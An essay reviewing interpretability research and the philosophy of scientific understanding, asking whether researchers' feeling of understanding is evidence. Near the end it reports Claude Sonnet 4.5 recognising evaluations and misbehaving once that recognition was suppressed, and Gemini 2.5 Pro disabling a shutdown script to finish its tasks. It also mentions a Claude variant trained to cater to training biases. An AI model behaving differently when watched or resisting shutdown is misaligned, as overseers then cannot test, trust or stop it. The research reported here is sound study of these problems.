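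Nobody has such an answer key for a real language model. Researchers can, however, train two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the two can learn different features. Suppose a researcher's label for a feature in one autoencoder predicts exactly when that feature fires, but the other autoencoder has no such feature. The researcher understands something real about how the first autoencoder divided up the model's activity, but has not yet shown that the model divides it up the same way.

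## Researchers' accounts of whole mechanisms

Labels describe single neurons or features. Researchers write mechanism accounts to explain how a network gets from input to output. These accounts identify the parts that produce a behaviour and describe what each part contributes.

Researchers can test an account by changing the activity of a part it names and checking whether the output changes as the account implies. This tests what Ylikoski calls control. They can also use the account to predict the network's outputs on held-out cases, which tests what he calls anticipation.

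Small networks make both tests easier because researchers can run every possible input and know the mathematics of the task. Three teams have studied nearly the same small network, and the two later teams each found something that earlier researchers had missed.

### Combining shuffles

Five people sit in five numbered seats, and a shuffle is any rule for moving them around the seats. If we swap seats 1 and 2 and then swap seats 2 and 3, the person who started in seat 1 ends up in seat 3. If we make the same swaps in the other order, that person ends up in seat 2. In either order, two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle.

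The shuffles form a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. One member must change nothing, like the shuffle that leaves everyone seated, and every member must have a member that undoes it. When we combine three in a row, it must not matter whether we combine the first pair or the last pair first. The hours on a clock also form a group, in which 9 and 5 combine to make 2.

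Five seats allow 120 shuffles, and so 14,400 ordered pairs. The researchers trained networks to take a pair and name the combined shuffle. A network receives only an arbitrary code for each shuffle, with no information about seats. It has one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number for one shuffle to a number for the other and replaces a negative total with zero:

neuron's output = max(0, number for first shuffle + number for second shuffle)

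The network then scores all 120 possible answers by adding up the neurons' outputs with different weights, and the highest score wins.

### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. Such an assignment is a *representation* of the group. On the proposed account, the network turns shuffles *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer *c* by

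score of *c* = trace of (matrix of *a* × matrix of *b* × matrix that undoes *c*)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it leaves no change at all, and the trace is then as large as it can be.

On a clock, for example, adding an hour turns the hand by 30 degrees, and the trace of the matrix for a turn of θ is 2 cos θ. The score of each candidate answer to 9 + 5 is the trace for the turn that remains after subtracting the candidate from the sum. The candidate 2 leaves no turn and scores 2, the candidate 3 leaves a turn of 30 degrees and scores about 1.73, and the candidate 8 leaves half a turn and scores −2.

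Chughtai and colleagues supported the account with evidence from a network trained on the 120 shuffles. The scores closely followed the traces of just two representations, which together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other uses a single number, +1 if a shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The same two representations accounted for almost all the variation in the numbers the network converted its inputs into. The researchers could also recover the matrix of the combined shuffle from the neurons' activity with very little error.

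Finally, they removed parts of the network's activity. Removing the part that matched the combined 4 × 4 matrix raised the network's error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing the parts that matched the two separate inputs made no difference. The researchers found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

But the account didn't explain how the neurons multiply. A neuron can add two numbers and cut off negative totals, and it is not straightforward to multiply matrices that way. In the neurons that used the 4 × 4 matrices, the combined matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in activity, and 12.1% of the variation matched nothing in the account. The researchers suspected that this remainder was a by-product of the multiplication.

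### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the simple case of +1 and −1. They noticed that a typical neuron outputs the same number for every shuffle in a large family, called a *coset*, such as all the shuffles that send the person in seat 5 to seat 2.

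In their example neuron, translated into seats, the number for the first shuffle depends only on where the person in seat 5 ends up, and the number for the second depends only on who ends up in seat 1.

| Seat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first shuffle moves the person in seat 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if the second shuffle moves the person here to seat 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

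Suppose the first shuffle moves the person in seat 5 to seat 4, which adds 2 to the neuron's total. If the second shuffle moves whoever is in seat 4 to seat 1, it adds −2 and the total is zero. The total is zero only when the two seats match, which means the combined shuffle moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. So if the neuron fires, the combined shuffle does not make that move, and the network can lower the scores of all the answers that do. The neuron also doesn't fire when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to cover those cases. With neurons for all 25 pairs of seats, it can rule out every wrong answer.

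Stander and colleagues checked 128 networks trained on shuffles of five seats and 100 trained on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons fitted this pattern at least partly, and most fitted it almost perfectly. When the researchers reversed the sign of the numbers for one of the two shuffles in the five-seat networks, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0%, because matching seats no longer cancelled. Reversing both left it at 100%. They also changed the neurons in these networks so that a negative total counted as a positive one instead of zero. On the coset account, each neuron would then fire for every mismatch, so the network's error should fall. The error did fall, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

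### Why the matrix account had seemed complete

Stander and colleagues concluded that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted cosets equally well. In the seating example, the trace of each 4 × 4 matrix equals the number of people the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. A network that multiplied matrices would therefore rank answers in the same order as one that counted how many seats each answer got right, so the match between scores and traces could not show which method the network used.

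The interventions also could not distinguish the two accounts. The activity of neurons that respond to cosets lines up with a few representations, so removing those patterns would ruin the network's performance under either account. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the patterns mattered, but not what the network computed with them.

Both teams wrote that they had reverse engineered such networks completely. Stander and colleagues added that they became confident in their understanding only after their interventions. A third team then found that the coset account was incomplete too.

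### Turning an account into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) asked whether an account of a network allows someone to prove that the network is accurate with less work than checking every pair of inputs. The usual test, predicting the network's outputs, would be useless here because these networks are almost always right, so anyone who can combine two shuffles could pass it.

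Their program uses the account to build an idealised copy of the network that works exactly as described. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates the copy's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must also be right. The share of pairs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A wrong account can't raise this minimum above the true accuracy, because the copy would differ too much from the real network for the extra pairs to pass.

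Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 120 shuffles. The guarantee from the coset account was 0% for all of them. The guarantee from their own account was nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Computing it took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check all 14,400 pairs.

Their account also describes how the neurons fit together. The coset account requires only that a neuron's numbers cancel when the seats match, and many sets of numbers would do that. If the numbers for seats 2 and 3 were almost equal, for example, the neuron would hardly respond when the two shuffles differed between those seats. The coset account also does not specify most of the weights with which neurons affect the scores.

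Wu and colleagues found that the 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points, just as the shuffles rearrange people among seats. Each neuron uses a pair of these points, and a full set has one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Written in terms of the seats, all 25 neurons use the same five numbers, apart from scaling. This makes a candidate's score depend only on how it differs from the right answer, so the program needs to run the idealised copy only once.

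The new account also explained an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues that networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and so 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues proved that their description of a single neuron's input numbers is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined, so the three accounts do not simply contradict one another. The earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons together produce the answer.

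A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an account is false, because a rough calculation can produce that result even for a good account. But when Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their proofs had failed, they found that many differed from their account. In some, the neurons did not share the same numbers, and in others some of the 25 pairs were missing. Through the failed proofs, they had found networks they did not understand. They estimated that their account succeeded for about half the networks, all trained on one group.

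They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an account if the output does not change as expected, but here the expected change was only weak evidence for the coset account.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

Researchers studying the group networks had every possible input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs predicts its behavior on unfamiliar ones.

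Researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training examples. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. The string "(())" passes both rules, while "))((" passes only the first. The networks never saw strings like "))((" in training, so the researchers tested each network on 1,000 of them to see which rule it had learned.

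The researchers looked for a pattern in the networks' *heads*, the units that carry out attention. At the end of a string, some heads separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They guessed that a network with such a head followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, and 68% of all the networks that followed the rule had one.

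The researchers also tested how well such guesses worked on networks held back from the analysis. They measured the chance that a method would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
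| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knew only a network's training settings, such as its number of layers, would have done best as long as other networks with those settings had already been tested, but the internal pattern was more useful when the settings were new.

The researchers then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. If the bracket-tracking heads implemented the nesting rule, this should have made the networks follow it less closely. It did so in networks where a head always favoured the positions that broke the rule. But in the more common kind, where the favoured positions depended on how the string ended, the networks followed the rule more closely. The attention pattern was a good sign that these networks followed the rule, even though the heads were interfering with it. Someone who believed that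 the heads carried out the rule would have made correct predictions from a mistaken explanation.

The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6 percentage points on average. A researcher who had tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns did not matter.

Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the result in 79 networks that turned statements into questions. For example, "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a network that simply moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". Fifty-nine of the networks had a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, and 76% of those followed the correct grammatical rule, but the reported figures imply that about 67% of all 79 did. Using the head's presence to predict whether a network followed the rule would have been right about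 72% of the time, only five points better than assuming that every network followed it. Disabling these heads made almost no difference.

### Do internal tools improve predictions?

Li and colleagues needed many networks whose behaviour they already knew, but an auditor usually has one network and can query it only a limited number of times. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools for inspecting a network's internals help in that situation, using what amounts to a simulation gain for each tool.

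They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. For instance, a model might decide whether to buy a car from ten facts such as its colour and year, only one to four of which affected the answer. They trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to explain a false rule with confidence, and a third to give no explanation.

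Language models, not people, made the predictions. GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and generated a candidate rule for them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases.

| What the predictor had besides ten decisions | Accuracy: no explanation trained | Accuracy: true explanation trained | Accuracy: false explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
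| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching and gradients, both forms of feature attribution, were the only internal tools that reliably helped. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing, which describe the network's internal parts, did not. When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool.

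Even the best gains were modest. A simple program given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, and relevance patching beat it by at most 3.1 points. But relevance patching revealed more than the gain in accuracy suggests. In the models with no trained explanation, it raised the predictor's combined score for identifying the facts that mattered from 62% to 78%, but ten examples were often too few to work out the exact thresholds.

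Zhong and colleagues traced the difference between tools to what each one measures. Gradient-based scores varied mainly with whether a fact mattered to the decision. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were present in the input, whether or not the model used them. The researchers also had an AI agent work for about 25 hours, trying 78 ways to improve the predictor, but the predictor gained only another one or two points. These results come from a small model with artificial rules, and other predictors might make better use of the tools.

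### Tracing the steps inside Claude

The most ambitious accounts concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They use a method from *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a replacement model by swapping some of the original's layers for features that people can label. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows the active features and how they influenced one another and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude.

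Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested many of their accounts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself. They labelled and grouped the features before they saw the results.

| Behaviour | Account | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas | Claude works out "Texas", then "Austin" | Replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones | Claude answered "Sacramento" |
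| Rhyming a couplet | Claude settles on the final word before it writes the line | Inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 random poems | The line ended with that word 70% of the time |
| Giving the opposite of "small" in three languages | The same features represent "opposite" in each language | Replaced them with features for "synonym" | Claude gave a synonym in the right language |
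| Predicting the year of a journal volume | Claude reuses a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 | Replaced it with one for 9 and 9 | The year changed from 1995 to 1998 |
| Choosing a question to ask a pregnant patient | Claude represents the diagnosis of preeclampsia without naming it | Suppressed the preeclampsia features | Claude asked about a symptom of a different condition |

These results are more specific than a drop in accuracy, because many faults could stop Claude from answering "Austin", but few accounts would lead anyone to expect "Sacramento". However, some interventions needed much stronger activity than Claude normally shows. For example, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their usual level to make Claude give synonyms instead of opposites.

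Lindsey and colleagues proposed that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch off this default. When they tested this, activating the "known answer" features made Claude invent a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, but activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to say which sport Michael Jordan played. They concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

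The researchers also tested their accounts of why Claude refuses to write an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia, and of a version of Claude trained to cater to biases in its own training process. For three other medical examples, they published graphs without reporting interventions. In one, Claude suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain, and they could not tell from the graph whether it had weighed one diagnosis against another.

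All of these are cases in which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They added that the fraction was hard to measure precisely and that, even in the successful cases, they had found only a small part of the mechanism. The quarter measures felt understanding, because it counts the prompts that left the researchers satisfied rather than those on which their accounts passed a test.

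They reported that a trained reader can often spot the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and form an overall picture in an hour or two, though testing that picture can take longer. They also found the raw graphs of little use without the interactive display they had built. This may partly explain why circuit tracing did not help in *Pando*, where the predictor received the method's output for ten decisions but could not explore it or intervene.

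## Whether a researcher's sense of understanding is evidence

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An outsider has to decide how much that satisfaction shows about Claude. A sceptic can argue that a researcher's sense of understanding is weak evidence:

1. The feeling responds to cues such as smooth delivery and a coherent story, which false accounts can also have.
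2. Among the users whom experimenters have tested, the feeling tracks predictive success only weakly.
3. Researchers judge their accounts with the same faculties as users, and have no expert answer to check them against.
4. A researcher's feeling is therefore weak evidence until someone has calibrated it, by comparing it with how often the researcher turns out to be right.

### Coherence, hindsight and overconfidence

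Scientists often accept an explanation because it feels right. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, J. D. Trout (2002) argues that this feeling is a poor guide to truth. The physician Galen blamed melancholy on black bile. The astronomer Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, partly because he thought the changing length of the day would make no sense otherwise. Both accounts were false, though they were coherent and fitted what people already believed.

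Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, one of which is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trip, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Between three and six months after the trip, 84% of them showed this bias.

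Anyone who explains an event already knows how it turned out. A researcher who labels a neuron has just read the passages that make it fire, and the label may seem obvious only for that reason. Trout gives the example of a plane crash. Investigators may find that the crew were tired, the weather was bad and someone misheard a radio message, and feel that they know why the plane came down. But these things happen on many flights that land safely, so the list would not help anyone predict the next crash.

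The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people about common causes of death in the United States and had them give the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 (99% confidence), they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Trout adds that physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident even about their own subjects. He suspects that the sense of understanding prompts people to stop considering alternatives, which would help false explanations survive.

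Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is fallible but thinks Trout chose the wrong evidence. Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and other psychologists have disputed that people are overconfident in general. Ylikoski relies instead on Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, which tested people's understanding of explanations and do not assume a general bias. These experiments are stronger evidence against trusting the feeling, although their participants explained things such as zippers and were not doing research.

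A defender of the sense of understanding can reply that coherence is often a good sign. Trout gives the example of the physicist Jean Perrin, who in 1913 thought it almost certain that molecules exist because very different kinds of measurement had given the same figure for their number. Perrin had good reason to be satisfied, because the measurements could have disagreed. Ptolemy, by contrast, was mostly checking his account against beliefs he already held. Coherence is good evidence when it connects results that could have conflicted, but poor evidence when one person has made up all the parts of the story. Accounts of mechanism can have both kinds of coherence. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before they saw the results of their interventions, so the results could have contradicted the labels. A story that someone reads off a graph afterwards has not been tested in this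 way.

### When the feeling tracks accuracy

Felt understanding is only weakly linked to predictive success, but in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings of understanding did track accuracy among people shown fully correct heatmaps. Interpretability researchers might say they most resemble this group, since they study a network's real activity and nobody has deliberately corrupted their evidence.

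To rely on their sense of understanding, researchers, like other users, would first have to know that the explanation was correct, which is what the feeling was supposed to tell them. Trout noticed this circularity. He writes that in explanation "there is no substitute for simply being (approximately) right", and he doubts that the sense of understanding contributes anything if it goes with truth only when we already have a good theory.

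Baer and colleagues also suggest that self-reports may be least informative among people who predict badly, the group for whom they would matter most. This finding is tentative because it comes from splitting people by score, which tends to weaken any correlation within each half.

If a researcher's explanations of a certain kind have usually predicted held-out cases correctly, their sense of understanding the next one deserves more weight as evidence. The predictions have to be checked first, independently of that feeling, because the feeling gets some of its credibility from those results.

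### What experience does for experts

Ylikoski gives several reasons to expect scientists to overrate their understanding. Their minds work like everyone else's. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanations with an expert's, but scientists working on open questions have no expert answer to consult. Journals give authors detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often end up vague or only implied. Scientists also rely on colleagues in other specialities whose work they are not competent to judge, and everyone involved has an incentive to sound knowledgeable. Ylikoski presents these reasons as hypotheses because he found little research that tested them.

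Interpretability researchers can answer that having the network itself is better than having an expert. They can read every weight, run any input, change any part and see what happens. Few sciences offer such fast and complete feedback, and it does correct mistakes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues learned from an intervention that their account of how Claude handles familiar names was incomplete.

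An experiment can expose a mistaken account only if the correct account implies a different result. Many of the experiments on the group networks could not do this, because the matrix and coset accounts implied the same result. Researchers also need feedback on whether their confidence is justified. Trout cites a study in which psychologists eliminated people's overconfidence with a persistent programme of specially prepared feedback, but he points out that scientists get nothing like it. An intervention shows only whether one account survived, so a researcher would need a record of many accounts to learn how often those that felt equally convincing have failed.

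Studies of professionals give some idea of how much experience helps. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched eleven data scientists use tools that chart how much each fact about a person contributes to a model's prediction. The models used decision trees, not neural networks, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

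Only four of the eleven participants noticed the jump. One noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names, and three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, but they could have known that without the tool. Few participants in this study or in a survey of 197 data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they had received a tutorial. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model, even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less.

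In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 119 people who had experience in machine learning. Everyone explored a dataset and a model and answered questions about them. One group had no interpretability tools, two groups had static charts, and two groups had interactive toolkits. People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as people without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The interactive toolkits took more mental effort and did not solve the problem.

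The researchers think people settled for an answer that seemed good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. If asked what change would make the model predict that a 37-year-old survivor had died, someone might suggest raising the passenger's age to 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. The answer is plausible but wrong, because this passenger was in first class. Someone who notices only that the answer makes sense has no reason to keep checking.

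In exploratory analyses, experience with machine learning did not protect people from this habit, and lower confidence tended to go with more accurate answers. The tools may have made people both surer and less careful, so this does not show that doubt improves accuracy. The two studies by Kaur and colleagues give different impressions of experience, but they measured different things. In the first, experience made people less willing to accept a model with nonsensical charts, and in the second, it did not reliably help them answer questions about a model.

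Expertise can also make people overrate themselves. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more expertise were more confident that they could explain things, and were surprised by how much they did not know when they tried. People with more education generally judged themselves accurately, but they overrated their ability to explain the subject they had studied most. The paper attributes this to their having forgotten details without noticing. An interpretability researcher who worked out a mechanism a year ago could overrate their ability to explain it for the same reason. In related research on whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more persuasive, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that experts were no better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones.

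None of these participants were researchers judging their own explanations of a neural network, so the studies cannot show how well researchers do this. They do give reason to doubt that professional training is enough to make a sense of understanding reliable.

### Understanding as skill with a theory

Someone could accept all of this and object that the sceptic is discussing the feeling of understanding rather than understanding itself. *Making sense of understanding* (2004), the philosopher Henk de Regt's reply to Trout, defends a pragmatic conception of understanding that does help scientists gain knowledge. The podcast Brain Inspired summarises this understanding as a skill, the ability to work productively with a theory, for example by saying roughly what will happen without doing the calculations. The summary distinguishes this skill from the feeling of something clicking.

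In *Scientific understanding: truth or dare?*, de Regt identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to predict how its target will behave. On this view, the theory must be intelligible to the scientists who use it, but it does not have to be true. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but someone who can use Newton's theory to work out where a ball will land understands something about falling balls. Similarly, a researcher who can look at an unfamiliar network and say which part to disable has a useful skill, even if their theory of networks is only roughly right.

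In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout replies that de Regt misread him. Trout says he had distinguished genuine from counterfeit understanding and criticised only the counterfeit kind. He also argues that de Regt obscures the nature of scientific explanation by focusing on scientists' skills and on how intelligible they find their theories.

The two disagree less than this exchange suggests about whether the feeling is evidence. If understanding is the ability to predict with a theory, a researcher's sense of grasping a network is weak evidence until the researcher has made some correct predictions. In his reply, de Regt is therefore defending understanding but not the feeling of it. They mainly disagree about false theories that predict well, such as the belief that the bracket-tracking heads implemented the nesting rule. On de Regt's view, someone who held that belief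 had some understanding of the networks, because the belief helped predict which networks followed the rule. Testing predictions about interventions as well as ordinary outputs would show how far that understanding goes.

Ylikoski points out that scientists often work hard to master a theory and may then mistake their understanding of the theory for an understanding of what it describes. A person can master a theory that everyone knows to be false. Interpretability researchers face the same risk whenever they study a network through a substitute. An attribution graph of Claude, for instance, describes a replacement model, so a researcher could become expert at reading these graphs and still be wrong about Claude.

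### Patterns too intricate to be chance

Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* gives the best defence of trusting what a researcher sees. It begins with the alternative of reducing everything to numbers. Anscombe's quartet, a set of four graphs, shows how misleading this can be. All four sets of points have nearly the same average, spread and correlation, but one is scattered around a line, another follows a smooth curve, and a third forms a straight line with a single stray point.

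Olah and Jermyn's own team tried a change to the way it trained sparse autoencoders, called tanh regularisation. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised that they were misleading only after inspecting the features themselves. Olah and Jermyn complain that some papers define a score, assume that it measures the property of interest and then measure the score with great care, which is wasted effort if the assumption is wrong.

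They also argue that numbers are most useful when scientists already know which theories to compare. One well-chosen measurement can decide between two theories of gravity. But a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines would not have considered nuclear reactions, and no measurement comparing the other theories would have led them to the idea. Interpretability is at a similar stage, since researchers still debate whether it makes sense to divide a network into features. They need detailed observations to learn which ideas to test.

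Olah and Jermyn judge whether such an observation is real by looking for a *signal of structure*, a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measurement. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he did not need a statistical test, because the cells were too orderly to be noise and too detailed to be a flaw in the lens. They would have been just as convincing if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and left those out of his report, whereas a statistical result is much weaker evidence if someone picked it from hundreds.

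Olah and Jermyn think neural networks offer similar sights. Google's DeepDream program alters a photograph to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, which fills the image with elaborate shapes that were not in the original. In the image network Inception V1, the weights between neurons that respond to curves form a detailed, regular pattern. People can disagree about what these patterns mean, but Olah and Jermyn think something is clearly there.

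As they acknowledge, this argument is strong only if the structure could not have come from anywhere else. Some heatmaps of an image network's decisions look striking and highly organised mostly because they reproduce the outlines of the photograph. Such a heatmap may still show something about the network, but its appearance cannot establish that. Researchers have to consider both the network and its input as sources of the pattern. In the experiments on networks with random weights, much of the structure came from the text, which shows how easily researchers can miss one of the two sources.

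Even when a pattern certainly comes from the network, the signal of structure doesn't show that a researcher understands it. Olah and Jermyn define the signal as reflecting real structure "even if we don't understand it". Hooke saw the walls of dead cells in cork well over a century before biologists proposed that all living things are made of cells. Similarly, the teams that studied the group networks saw the same regularities but disagreed about what computation produced them.

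Showing that a network has structure takes different evidence from showing what that structure does. A striking pattern may be a million times more likely if the network has real structure than if the researcher is looking at noise. But if two accounts of what the structure does both imply the same pattern, seeing it gives no reason to prefer either. A researcher who is impressed by the pattern can easily mistake confidence that it exists for confidence in an explanation of it.

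Olah and Jermyn admit that people can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research, and they want researchers to combine it with measurements where possible. Their argument justifies investigating a pattern before anyone can measure it, but not trusting the first explanation that makes the pattern seem clear.

### Putting a number on the feeling

Probability theory gives a way to state how much a feeling should change someone's mind:

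odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the feeling if the account is right ÷ chance of the feeling if it is wrong)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the feeling is not evidence, because wrong accounts produce it as often as right ones do. The further the ratio rises above 1, the stronger the evidence that the account is right.

Baer and colleagues found, for example, that 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% of people with the worst heatmaps, a ratio of about 1.6. If a participant is equally likely to come from either group, a report of understanding raises the probability that their heatmaps were fully correct from 50% to about 61%. If they don't report understanding, the probability falls to about 39%.

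A prediction score separates the same two groups far better. Of the people with correct heatmaps, 45% predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Nobody with the worst heatmaps did, and someone guessing would do so about 0.6% of the time. If people with the worst heatmaps also had a 0.6% chance, the likelihood ratio is about 75, and a score of at least 16 would raise the probability that a person had correct heatmaps from 50% to about 99%. A lower score is much weaker evidence that the heatmaps were bad, because more than half of the people with correct heatmaps also scored below 16.

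These figures come from people judging a simulated classifier, so they are not an estimate for interpretability researchers. They can still illustrate the conditions in which researchers work. An account of an unfamiliar network may well start out more likely to be wrong than right. If it has a one in ten chance of being right, a feeling of understanding with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises that chance to only about 15%.

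Researchers also consider many ideas. If each wrong idea has a 37% chance of feeling right, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of five wrong ideas will feel right is

1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 0.90

A researcher who keeps looking will therefore usually find a satisfying account, even if nobody has thought of the right one. Keil and Trout both describe the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop searching, so a researcher who follows it can settle on a wrong account.

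Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges, because colleagues who study the same graph see the same cues, and something that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others. If five people judged an account independently and each judgement had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, the combined ratio would be about 10, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 91%. In the study of DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen 3's reasoning, readers often agreed on which sentence mattered and were wrong.

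An experienced researcher's ratio could be much higher than 1.6. It would be 10 if they felt satisfied with 60% of their correct accounts and only 6% of their wrong ones. The studies of neuron labels and mechanism accounts did not measure how often researchers felt satisfied with accounts that later failed, so we can't use them to choose between these figures.

### Tasks and predictions as the standard

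Some interpretability researchers have stopped relying on their sense of understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a Google DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team includes Neel Nanda, who had worked on the matrix account of the group networks. The team warns that researchers can easily fool themselves, and that an intellectually satisfying idea may be neither true nor important. It proposes testing progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal.

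The team learned this partly from its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activity from a few features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what an improvement meant for understanding the network. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a network, but they have reduced their work on them.

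Like Olah and Jermyn, the DeepMind team had found that a summary number could mislead. Olah and Jermyn went back to looking closely at the features, while the DeepMind team looked for a number more clearly connected to something it cared about. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) illustrated the case for simple methods with an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found no misbehaviour in its usual tests, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a single pattern from the model's activity, misbehaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simpler method.

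*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows researchers to test their understanding with a prediction that could turn out false. The team had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They suspected from the model's written reasoning that conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, telling it clearly that shutdown took priority should stop the behaviour. When they did this, the model always complied. The result supports their explanation, but a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also have obeyed a clearer order.

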